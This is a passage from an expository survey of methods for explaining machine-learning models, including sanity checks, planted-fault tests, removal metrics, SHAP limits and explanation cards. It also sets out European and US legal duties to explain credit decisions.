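Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that any change in the map improves its score on the test, so pure noise scores extremely well. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output won't depend on it, whatever the top layers do, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation identified the influential parts better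 than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on what a model has learned, but they object to choosing or discarding methods by this test alone.

Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it but omits one common measure of similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its new methods, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three layers had received random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient. That seems right when the whole network is randomised, because a map that stays the same can't depend on training, but when only part of the network is randomised, even a failure is hard to interpret.

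### Planting a fault

A more demanding test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these pictures. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network classified 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

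They then made maps with 15 methods and compared each map with the one the same method gave for the background alone. On a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps about 0, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. They also compared the maps with a stricter ideal that gives all the weight to the background and none to the animal. On this comparison, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. So most of the maps revealed the background, though they also gave some weight to the animal.

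The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer could hardly have spotted the bad labels from the maps.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Across the three mapping methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps for the second model highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, usually because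 the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps.

In that experiment the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects. One task was to estimate children's stage of development from hand X-rays. The researchers added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound only if it moved fewer than 10%.

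When the X-ray contained the tag, maps of the faulty model were fairly close to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those, three of the four methods produced maps of the faulty model that were only weakly similar to maps of the sound model, at 0.35 to 0.39. This difference doesn't identify the tag as the problem, since the tag isn't in the image, and in practice the engineer would have no sound model for comparison. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

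The maps also gave false positives. When the researchers put the tag on dog photographs and gave them to a sound model, which ignored the tag, the maps still highlighted it. These maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map for a *faulty* model, while maps from the faulty model itself had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88. A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Pasting the tag into other images and rerunning the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, is a much better test.

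A second group, of 200 testers, rated dog-breed classifiers with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. Testers who were not warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The difference is small, and a rating of 3 does not amount to a rejection. Among those who were warned, only the users of TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user has chosen in advance, so it could show these testers whether the model relied on a suspected shortcut.

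These experiments are several years old and used image networks that are small by current standards. Their main lesson is that explanations are more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for finding an unsuspected one. That probably still holds, because it concerns the user as much as the network, and it is another reason to aim checks at particular faults.

### Removing what matters

If an explanation names the features that mattered, removing them should change the prediction. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 80% chance of refusal and the explanation names two debts. Without the debts the chance falls to 30%. The drop of 50 points is called comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. The tester can also keep only the debts and remove everything else. If the chance of refusal is then 75%, the loss of 5 points is called sufficiency, for which a lower number is better. With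 s for the model's score, x for the case and R for the named features:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

For images, testers often remove regions one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and record how fast the model's score falls. They can also start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, in which case a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. Chen and colleagues' experiment with LendingClub borrowers was also a removal test, because they replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with averages.

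A tester can't remove a feature from a table or a photograph without putting something in its place, such as an average, a blur or random pixels. The altered case may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the case is strange rather than because the feature mattered. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on data without the features, which avoids this problem but tests a different model from the one people want to understand.

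Removal tests can also mislead when features are redundant. If a lender's model penalises applicants who have either a recent default or a court judgment, and someone has both, removing just one leaves the penalty in place. Neither feature then appears to matter when each is tested separately.

A good score on a test is also weaker evidence of anything beyond that test when developers have optimised the method to score well on it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes one such method, which trains a second network to produce maps with good removal and restoration scores. The method is fast and also passes a randomisation test.

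### When methods and tests disagree

Different explanation methods often explain the same prediction very differently, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, citing work by Krishna and colleagues among others. This can happen even when none of the methods contains a mistake.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. An applicant has a short credit history and uses most of her available credit. Together, these raise her log-odds of default by 4 points, but either one alone would have no effect. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A Shapley method splits the joint effect between the two factors that produce it, while another method might measure how far the score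 would fall if one factor were normal.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender may state only two reasons, the Shapley method picks late payments and inquiries, and the other method picks the two remaining factors. Both columns are correct, but if the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, only the reasons in the right-hand column would prompt her to check it.

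It would be convenient if a test of faithfulness could settle which explanation is better, but the tests disagree too. Binder and colleagues had found a case of this in 2022, when Guided Backpropagation did badly under randomisation and well under removal. Shanklin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that three common criteria can each prefer a different explanation of the same prediction. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Setting a single feature to zero lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 point, depending on the feature. Three explanations, here called A, B and C, assign these amounts:

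| Explanation | Amounts for features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting the single falls (lower is better) | Sufficiency of its top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness of its top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts what happens when one feature changes, but its top two features, 1 and 2, produce a score of only 1 on their own, while B's top two produce a score of 7. Removing C's top two features lowers the score more than removing A's or B's. Shanklin and colleagues constructed this example to show that tests of an explanation can conflict, so it doesn't show how often they do.

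They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depended on these features, that they were enough to produce it, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. The test should depend on how people will use the explanation. The applicant with the receipt wants to know whether the decision would change without the repaid debt, so the lender should remove the debt from her record and rerun the model.

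### How much can one explanation reveal?

Even an exactly correct explanation may give its reader almost no information. Günther and colleagues point out that repeating the model's prediction would be a perfectly faithful explanation. They wanted to define what an explanation adds, and they stated their conclusion in the paper's original title, *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*.

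Their definition describes what a recipient can rule out. Suppose an applicant knows what general kind of model the lender uses, such as a decision tree. Her prediction eliminates every tree that would have given her a different score. Call the remaining set P. The explanation eliminates some more, which leaves a smaller set E. Now take a random sample S of other applicants and list every combination of predictions that the models in each set could make for them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that E allows fewer combinations than P:

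Pr( E restricted to S is a proper subset of P restricted to S ) > 0

If the lists are always the same, the explanation has told her nothing about how the model treats anyone else in any such sample.

An explanation can give the applicant the lender's whole formula, f = 10 + 2a − 3b. If she knows that the model is linear, she can reconstruct it from her own score and the slopes (+2 for years in the job and −3 for debts).

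But suppose the lender adds a ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000a). No score changes by more than 0.01, yet the slope for years now varies between −8 and +12, depending on the applicant's exact time in the job. A report that her slope is −8 would be correct, but it would suggest that more time in the job lowers her score, when an extra year still raises it by about two points. If she can't rule out such ripples, she can't reliably infer anything about other positions from the slope at her own.

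Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several popular methods. Slopes, SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals and anchors are all uninformative if the model's complexity is not limited. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and no debts", that covers the applicant's case and usually leads to the decision the applicant received.

The proofs all rely on the fact that a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the explanation in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. For example, a counterfactual may show that the applicant would get the loan with four years in the job and two debts, but a deep enough decision tree could approve exactly that case and refuse every similar applicant.

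SHAP values can be matched in this way too, even though they depend on predictions across the data. Apart from the model's overall average, they depend only on cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can keep its predictions for those cases and change its predictions for any finite sample of others. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

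Explanations become informative again when the recipient knows something more:

| Explanation | Additional knowledge that makes it informative |
|---|---|
| Slopes at one point | Limits on how steep the model is and how quickly the steepness changes |
| SHAP values | A limit on the depth of the decision tree |
| Anchor | A limit on the depth of the tree, or a guarantee that the rule has no exceptions |
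| Counterfactual | A limit on the depth of the tree, or a limit on how fast the score can change together with the counterfactual's own score, or a guarantee that no closer case gets the other decision |

For example, suppose the pass mark is 12, a counterfactual case scores 15, and the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 3 points for each year in the job. The applicant then knows she would still get the loan if her time in the job differed from that in the counterfactual by up to a year and nothing else changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers supply such guarantees with each explanation.

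These theorems don't rule out every use of ordinary explanations. They concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty about a model that could be as complicated as its type allows. If real training procedures rarely produce such complicated functions, an explanation could still make some conclusions probable. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research. Their proofs also cover only tabular data, not text or images, and assume continuous features, for which two people almost never share an exact value. Some real features don't fit this assumption, such as number of debts, since many applicants have exactly two.

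However, their definition is easy to satisfy, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region. An explanation that fails therefore doesn't restrict the model in any region, however small. They illustrate the definition's weakness with a random forest whose decision switches back a very short distance from the counterfactual. Someone with access to the model can discover this by trying nearby cases, but an applicant who receives a letter can't.

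Two members of the team, Bordt and von Luxburg, argued with Eric Raidl in 2025 that people should think of explanations as statistics of a function. The average income of a town is correct and can be used to answer some questions about its residents, even though it doesn't show what any one of them earns. Similarly, a SHAP value correctly summarises a model, but someone has to work out which questions it can be used to answer. On this view, many disputes about faithfulness arise because people try to use one number to answer a question it doesn't address.

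### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin sees these difficulties as a reason for developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions altogether. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation as the model. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If a short rule reproduces a lender's decisions for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decisions for the other 10%, who can't know that they are in that group. Even for the 90%, the rule may use different features from the lender's model to reach the same decision. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

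A common objection is that readable models predict less well, and the evidence in the earlier examples is mixed. For pneumonia, the readable model was the most accurate of those that Caruana and colleagues compared. For the Portuguese pupils, the neural network predicted much better than the linear model, but it used all the features and the linear model used only one, so we can infer little from the gap about how much readability reduces accuracy. A lender or hospital has good reason to try a readable model first when its data is a table whose columns already mean something to experts. These examples don't support the same advice for photographs or X-rays, where each column would be a single pixel.

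It is also not always obvious which models people can read. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. For example, some language models calculate attention weights, numbers that control how strongly each word feeds into the next step. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies around 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its answer.

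A model's size also affects how easy it is to read. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions in a row has at most 8 possible outcomes, while one with 20 has up to 1,048,576. The additive model for pneumonia is easier to read because a doctor can look at one curve at a time, but it has 46 features, so going through all of them would take some time.

People can read a model correctly and still miss what is wrong with it. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) list several experiments in which people struggled to find a model's faults even with the help of explanations. One, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, used a linear model of house prices, which is about as readable as a model can be.

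## How can a model's behaviour be explained to the people concerned?

A lender with a faithful explanation of its model must still decide what to tell each person. An engineer may want the whole formula, while branch staff and refused applicants have narrower questions and less time.

### What practitioners ask for

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies, about how they explain models at work. The researchers divide the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and test the model. Breakers know the subject, the business or the law, and look for faults in the model. Consumers, such as doctors and loan officers, use its output to make decisions.

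Many of the builders had tried SHAP and LIME, but they were generally uneasy about such methods. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's predictions for similar cases. One builder found that LIME gave very different results from run to run. The same builder said SHAP was consistent, but added, "I'm not saying that's good enough".

The people who received explanations often wanted something more specific than a ranking of features. A data scientist in healthcare learned from a doctor that doctors always look at five things. A ranking of 200 features was no use to the doctors, and even the top ten weren't much use if doctors couldn't act on them. The team needed several discussions to decide what to show. Selecting features this way makes an explanation easier to use, but it can also hide a fault. The COVID-19 networks relied partly on the side markers in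 X-rays, which would be left out of an explanation limited to the features doctors look at.

The head of machine learning at an internet company took a different approach. Her team noticed that many users' expectations had the form "a better grade should never count against anyone". They forced the model to obey such rules, as Vallon and colleagues did with their prostate cancer model, and guaranteed to users that higher grades and higher scores on a law-school admission test would never hurt. This guarantee explains little about how the model works, but it is easy to understand and holds in every case, whereas an averaged curve may not.

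Practitioners in healthcare and finance said that explanations matter most when the user and the model disagree, because without an explanation the user has no grounds for reconsidering. At banks, the disagreement is often about a refused loan. One interviewee said that sales representatives are often even more curious about the reason than the customer is. They want to turn the refusal into a loan, so they look for reasons they can act on.

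Companies also use explanations internally. Many model builders said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before understanding it better themselves. A few implied that merely having an explanation reassured people, because it looked like due diligence.

Hong and colleagues recruited their 22 interviewees through acquaintances and then those people's contacts. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so most of what the study reports about doctors and bank customers is second-hand.

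### What the reader already knows

An explanation also has to fit what its reader knows. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* replaces the usual scale from novice to expert with three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting in which people use the model. The table applies this scheme to lending.

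| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How a training algorithm works | How to run SHAP software | A feel for which settings cause trouble |
| Lending | Theories of credit risk | How to use the branch's scoring system | Having missed payments after losing a job |
| Surroundings | The history of redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods | Familiarity with other automated systems | Having grown up in such a neighbourhood |

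A single scale of expertise misses some of what people know. An applicant who was refused a loan and has never studied statistics would rank as a novice, but she knows which debts she has repaid, and she may know better than the developers why people on her street change jobs so often. An explanation in terms of debts and jobs, rather than log-odds, lets her use that knowledge.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* considers an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it leaves out the social context. If the model gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, for example, a full explanation would mention how hard it is for people with criminal records to find work. That is a lot to expect from a bank's letter to an applicant, but it seems reasonable for a report to a regulator.

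In this framework, people with any kind of knowledge may want to improve the model, comply with a rule, decide how much weight to give a prediction, justify a decision to someone else, find out how an organisation uses their data, learn about the subject, or contest a decision. The same information can serve several of these purposes. Evidence that a prediction is unreliable helps a loan officer decide whether to follow it and an applicant challenge it.

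The researchers tested the framework by using it to classify the people and needs described in 58 earlier papers. It fitted them well, which shows that it is a usable vocabulary. They did not test whether explanations designed with it work better.

### Describing the whole model on paper

In heavily regulated industries, some of the builders in Hong and colleagues' study start explaining a model before they build it. They work with auditors to write a "model white paper", which covers what each feature means, how they calculate it, and why using it should not break the law. A data engineer at a major bank said that working with the compliance team this early made it easier to win their trust later.

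A model card describes a finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed this format in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It is a short document in which the developers give

- the model's version, its makers and the type of algorithm
- the uses they intended and those they advise against
- the groups of people and the conditions for which performance might differ
- the performance measures they chose, and the data for training and testing
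- test results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations and any remaining warnings.

The lender's card could state that the model is for personal loans, not business loans. Next to the overall accuracy of 95%, it would give the lower figure for the self-employed. Senior staff who set the lending rules could then decide to review self-employed applicants by hand. But a standard model card describes how well a model performs and for whom. It needn't explain how income or debt affects the score, so the lender would have to add partial dependence plots or something similar to show this.

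### Reports for water managers

The forecasting competition that Molnar entered shows what a written explanation for decision-makers can contain. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water in the western states, held it with the company DrivenData. Competitors forecast how much water would flow past 26 sites over a season. For each site, they gave three volumes that the true volume should have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of falling below.

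DrivenData's *Water Supply Forecast Rodeo* made explaining the forecasts an optional bonus track, with $75,000 of the $500,000 in prizes. On the competition's forum, a user called jitters asked in *Clarification about "explainability"* what decision-makers want from an explanation. The organisers replied that they want to know why the forecast has these values and why it has changed since the last one.

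Competitors wrote short forecast summaries modelled on those of real forecasting agencies. A panel of technical experts judged them on usefulness, clarity, rigour and innovation, according to Moshontz and Qi's *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages*. Molnar won, and the judges particularly liked the waterfall plots, which start from one number and add a bar for each feature until they reach another. In the summary for the Owyhee River on 15 March 2023, Molnar used them to explain the forecast's difference from the historical average, its change since the previous forecast, and the width of the range between the 10% and 90% values.

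SHAP values can explain all three because they divide up any number that a computer calculates from the features. To explain uncertainty, Molnar applied them to the width of the range instead of the forecast:

w(x) = (90% forecast for x) − (10% forecast for x)

Explaining a change can be even simpler. If the model and the average stay the same, subtracting one date's SHAP values from the other's divides up the change. Here is an invented example in thousands of acre-feet, the unit that water managers use:

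| | 1 March | 15 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Snow | +90 | +150 | +60 |
| Earlier river flow | +30 | +50 | +20 |
| Forecast | 620 | 700 | +80 |

An official can see that three quarters of the increase came from the snow data, and can call someone who knows whether it snowed that much. If a failed snow gauge has made the forecast wrong, the official has a good chance of finding out.

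Molnar added "what-if" plots and charts that compared the current state of the river basin with the years 2004 to 2022. The runner-up, kamarain, compared each feature's SHAP value with its usual SHAP value. This helps a manager who knows that snow always matters and wants to know whether it matters more than usual this year.

Hydrologists may still misread such charts. The +150 in the table, for example, is not the amount of water that will come from melting snow. The EGU blog post *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026) similarly warns that SHAP values for flood models are not "a definitive ranking of real world flood drivers". Fleming, Vesselinov and Goodbody (2021), in *Augmenting geophysical interpretation of data-driven operational water supply forecast modeling*, say a core requirement of water supply forecasting systems is that people can explain results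 in terms of known processes and conditions in the climate and the rivers. A SHAP value for snow doesn't do this by itself, so somebody who understands the river has to connect the chart to the physics.

The prizes show that experts found the summaries clear and useful. The competition did not measure whether water managers made better decisions with them.

### What a refused applicant will assume

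Water managers get a new forecast every few weeks and can learn to read its charts, but a loan applicant may get only one letter. Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards for readers like the applicant, and they begin with the conclusions such a reader is likely to draw.

In one example, a loan applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 so that she can save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

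The bank's counterfactual describes only one person whom the model would approve for a loan, aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000. Her plan relies on further assumptions about how the model treats other cases.

Suppose the bank uses a decision tree. Among people who earn at least $45,000, it approves only those who are younger than 33½ and have between $13,500 and $20,000 in their account. The upper limit makes no sense, but a tree could learn it if the few people with larger balances in the old records happened to default. In the table, x₀ is the applicant's current details, x_C is the counterfactual, f is the model's score and t is the pass mark.

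| What she assumes | As a condition on the model | How it fails with this tree |
|---|---|---|
| More than $14,000 is also enough (monotonicity) | f stays at or above t however far the balance rises above its value in x_C | With $21,000, the bank refuses her |
| Other changes along the way don't matter (stability of the counterfactual) | f(x) ≥ t for every case x in some box around x_C | At 34, the bank refuses her |
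| Similar people get the same advice (stability around the input) | f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for every case x in some box around x₀ | Someone who has $3,000 and adds the same $10,000 ends up with $13,000, and the bank refuses them |

A "box" here means a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The last assumption matters for other people, and it also matters for her if the bank's record of her balance is slightly wrong or if a friend in a similar position follows her advice.

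Real models can fail in these ways too. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 20 trees on Californian census records to predict whether people have a high income. In their example, a person who worked more hours than the counterfactual suggested would lose the favourable prediction. They concede that a bank may be unlikely to use such an odd model, but the applicant can't assume that.

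### What the card adds

The bank can check these assumptions, because it has the model. On an explanation card, it gives the counterfactual together with the limits within which the advice holds. For a decision tree, these limits are easy to find. Every question on the way to an approval sets a limit on one feature, such as "age below 33½", and together the limits form a box in which the decision stays the same. For the 32-year-old, the card could read:

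> We would approve your loan with a balance between $13,500 and $20,000, as long as you are younger than 33½ and earn at least $45,000. If you are older or your income is lower when you reapply, we may refuse you again.

She now knows that her two-year plan won't work and that she would have to save faster. She may also ask why the bank won't lend to her at 34. If the limit looks indefensible when written down, it may well be, and the bank might prefer to discover this itself while writing the card.

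Günther and colleagues made cards of this kind from two public data sets. One card, from a German data set, is for a loan applicant without savings. The bank advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice also holds for larger amounts, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The applicant's housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. Applicants younger than 26½ with no checking account and little in savings get the same advice.

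The other card is for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week and for whom a model predicts a low income. To get a favourable prediction, this person would need a master's degree and a 32-hour week. The advice also holds for longer hours, but only "as long as your education does not exceed a master's degree", so a doctorate might unexpectedly undo the benefit.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative, in their sense, if it is stable in either of the two ways in the table. Monotonicity alone doesn't make it informative when features are continuous, because it covers only cases that match the counterfactual exactly in everything except the balance, and almost no real applicant does. The card also has to give the size of the box, which could be as small as a few cents and a few days.

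The limits on a correct card come from one branch of the tree, and other branches may also lead to approval. The applicant can therefore rely on the advice within these limits, but she can't conclude that the bank will refuse her outside them. Günther and colleagues made their counterfactual cards only for single decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, so the bank can't read the limits off one branch and would need another way to find them. The applicant also can't be sure that the bank will still be using the same model in two years, unless the bank promises that too.

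### What does −0.22 for age mean?

SHAP values are harder to put on a card because their meaning is less obvious. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and wants to know whether to trust its prediction for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for age is −0.22.

The doctor can use a SHAP dependence plot to check whether similar patients of about this age have similar values. The plot has a dot for each patient, with age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value for age on the vertical axis. In one of the models that Günther and colleagues trained, most patients around 43 have values between about −0.3 and −0.1, so −0.22 is typical. In another model, a random forest trained on the same data, patients of almost the same age have both positive and negative values, so the doctor can infer little about other patients from one patient's value.

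Even if the values are stable and 53-year-olds have a SHAP value of about zero, it does not follow that this patient's score would rise by 0.22 if the patient were ten years older, or that risk rises with age in general.

A small invented model shows why. Let a be the patient's age in decades above or below the average of 53. Let b be +1 for patients who get chest pain when they exercise (angina) and −1 for those who don't. Half the patients have angina, whatever their age. The score is

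f = 0.66a + 0.88ab

and its average is 0. Our patient is 43 and has no angina, so a = −1 and b = −1, and the score is −0.66 + 0.88 = 0.22. Revealing age first changes the expected score from 0 to −0.66, because the angina term averages out. Revealing angina first changes nothing, and age then brings the score to 0.22. The SHAP value for age is the average of −0.66 and +0.22, which is −0.22. Angina gets the rest, +0.44.

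| | At 43 | At 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for age | −0.22 | 0 | +0.22 |
| SHAP value for having no angina | +0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Score | +0.22 | 0 | **−0.22** |

The SHAP value for age rises by 0.22, but the patient's score falls by the same amount. A change in age also changes the SHAP value for angina, which a plot for age doesn't show. A reader would have no reason to suspect the plot, because the dots for all patients without angina lie on a straight, rising line.

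Günther and colleagues found the same reversal in a model with 100 small decision trees. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age. When they changed only this patient's age and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell.

### When the simple reading is nearly right

The doctor's reading is correct if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The lender's formula does this, and the pneumonia model would if it had no terms for pairs of features. In such an additive model, the SHAP value for age depends only on age, and a change in age that raises this value by 0.22 also raises the score by 0.22.

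Few complex models are additive everywhere, but one may be nearly additive for patients who resemble each other. To measure this, an analyst can take a group of similar patients and see how much the SHAP value for a feature still varies among patients who have the same value of that feature. Suppose this leftover variance is on average at most ε for each of the d features. Günther and colleagues prove that some additive model g then approximates f within the group, with

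mean squared error ≤ d²ε

The additive model replaces each SHAP value with its average among patients who share the same value of that feature. Each replacement introduces an error of typical size at most √ε. In the worst case, all d errors have the same sign and add up to d√ε, which gives a squared error of d²ε.

With d = 10 features and ε = 0.0001, each SHAP value typically differs from its average by only 0.01. The bound on the mean squared error is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the score, almost half the apparent rise of 0.22. The doctor is comparing two scores, one at 43 and one at 53, and their errors could add up to about 0.2. So even SHAP values this close to their averages don't guarantee that the rise is real. The error will often be smaller than the bound. If the ten errors were unrelated, for example, the mean squared error would be at most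 0.001, and the typical error about 0.03.

Günther and colleagues' card for the doctor includes a more direct check. It covers the patient and the 50 nearest neighbours, with a plot for each feature. The plot for age, for example, shows the neighbours' SHAP values as dots with a line through them. The analyst also draws each neighbour's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for age, shifted to pass through that neighbour's dot, and marks the highest and lowest of these curves with dotted lines. The doctor can read the plot as roughly showing how age affects the score if the band between the dotted lines is narrow and follows the dots, but not if the band is wide.

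In the invented model, the dots for patients without angina rise by 0.44 between the ages of 43 and 63, but the band is 0.88 wide at every age, so the card would reveal the problem. Günther and colleagues show real examples of both kinds. A wide band stops the doctor from relying on the explanation, but doesn't fix it.

The neighbours may not be very similar. On the published card, they are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol levels from 157 to 325, which covers a large share of the men a heart clinic sees. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that the card is fairly technical and hope that someone will find a simpler version. A doctor who only wants to know what the model would predict for this patient at 53 can change the age and run the model again, without using SHAP values.

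Nobody has yet tested the cards on users. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out which assumptions people really make and whether a card corrects them. They cite an experiment in which lay people found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand. This result is encouraging for the loan card but not for the plots.

### What the law requires in Europe

An applicant doesn't have to depend on the lender's goodwill. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. It has special rules for high-risk systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

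Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, the system's characteristics that are relevant to explaining its output. A bank that buys a scoring model is therefore entitled to this information from the seller.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. It doesn't apply to systems that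 are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

Lawmakers have postponed some of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Günther and colleagues report that Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the new dates for Article 13 don't by themselves determine when an applicant can first rely on Article 86.

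Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help with both articles. A provider would give the bank a card under Article 13, and the bank could use it to write to the applicant under Article 86. No authority has endorsed this. European standards bodies are still working on the technical standards that providers will probably follow, because a system that complies with them will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements.

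The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough.

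The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the company had actually used her data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

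The court's suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for the GDPR in 2017, but it doesn't remove the problem the cards address. If the 32-year-old were advised to raise her balance to $14,000, she would learn how different data would have changed the result, but she would still have a plan that fails.

The GDPR right covers only decisions without real human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act should be most useful where a loan officer considers the score and then decides.

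### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the current debate about AI. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, the notice must contain the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

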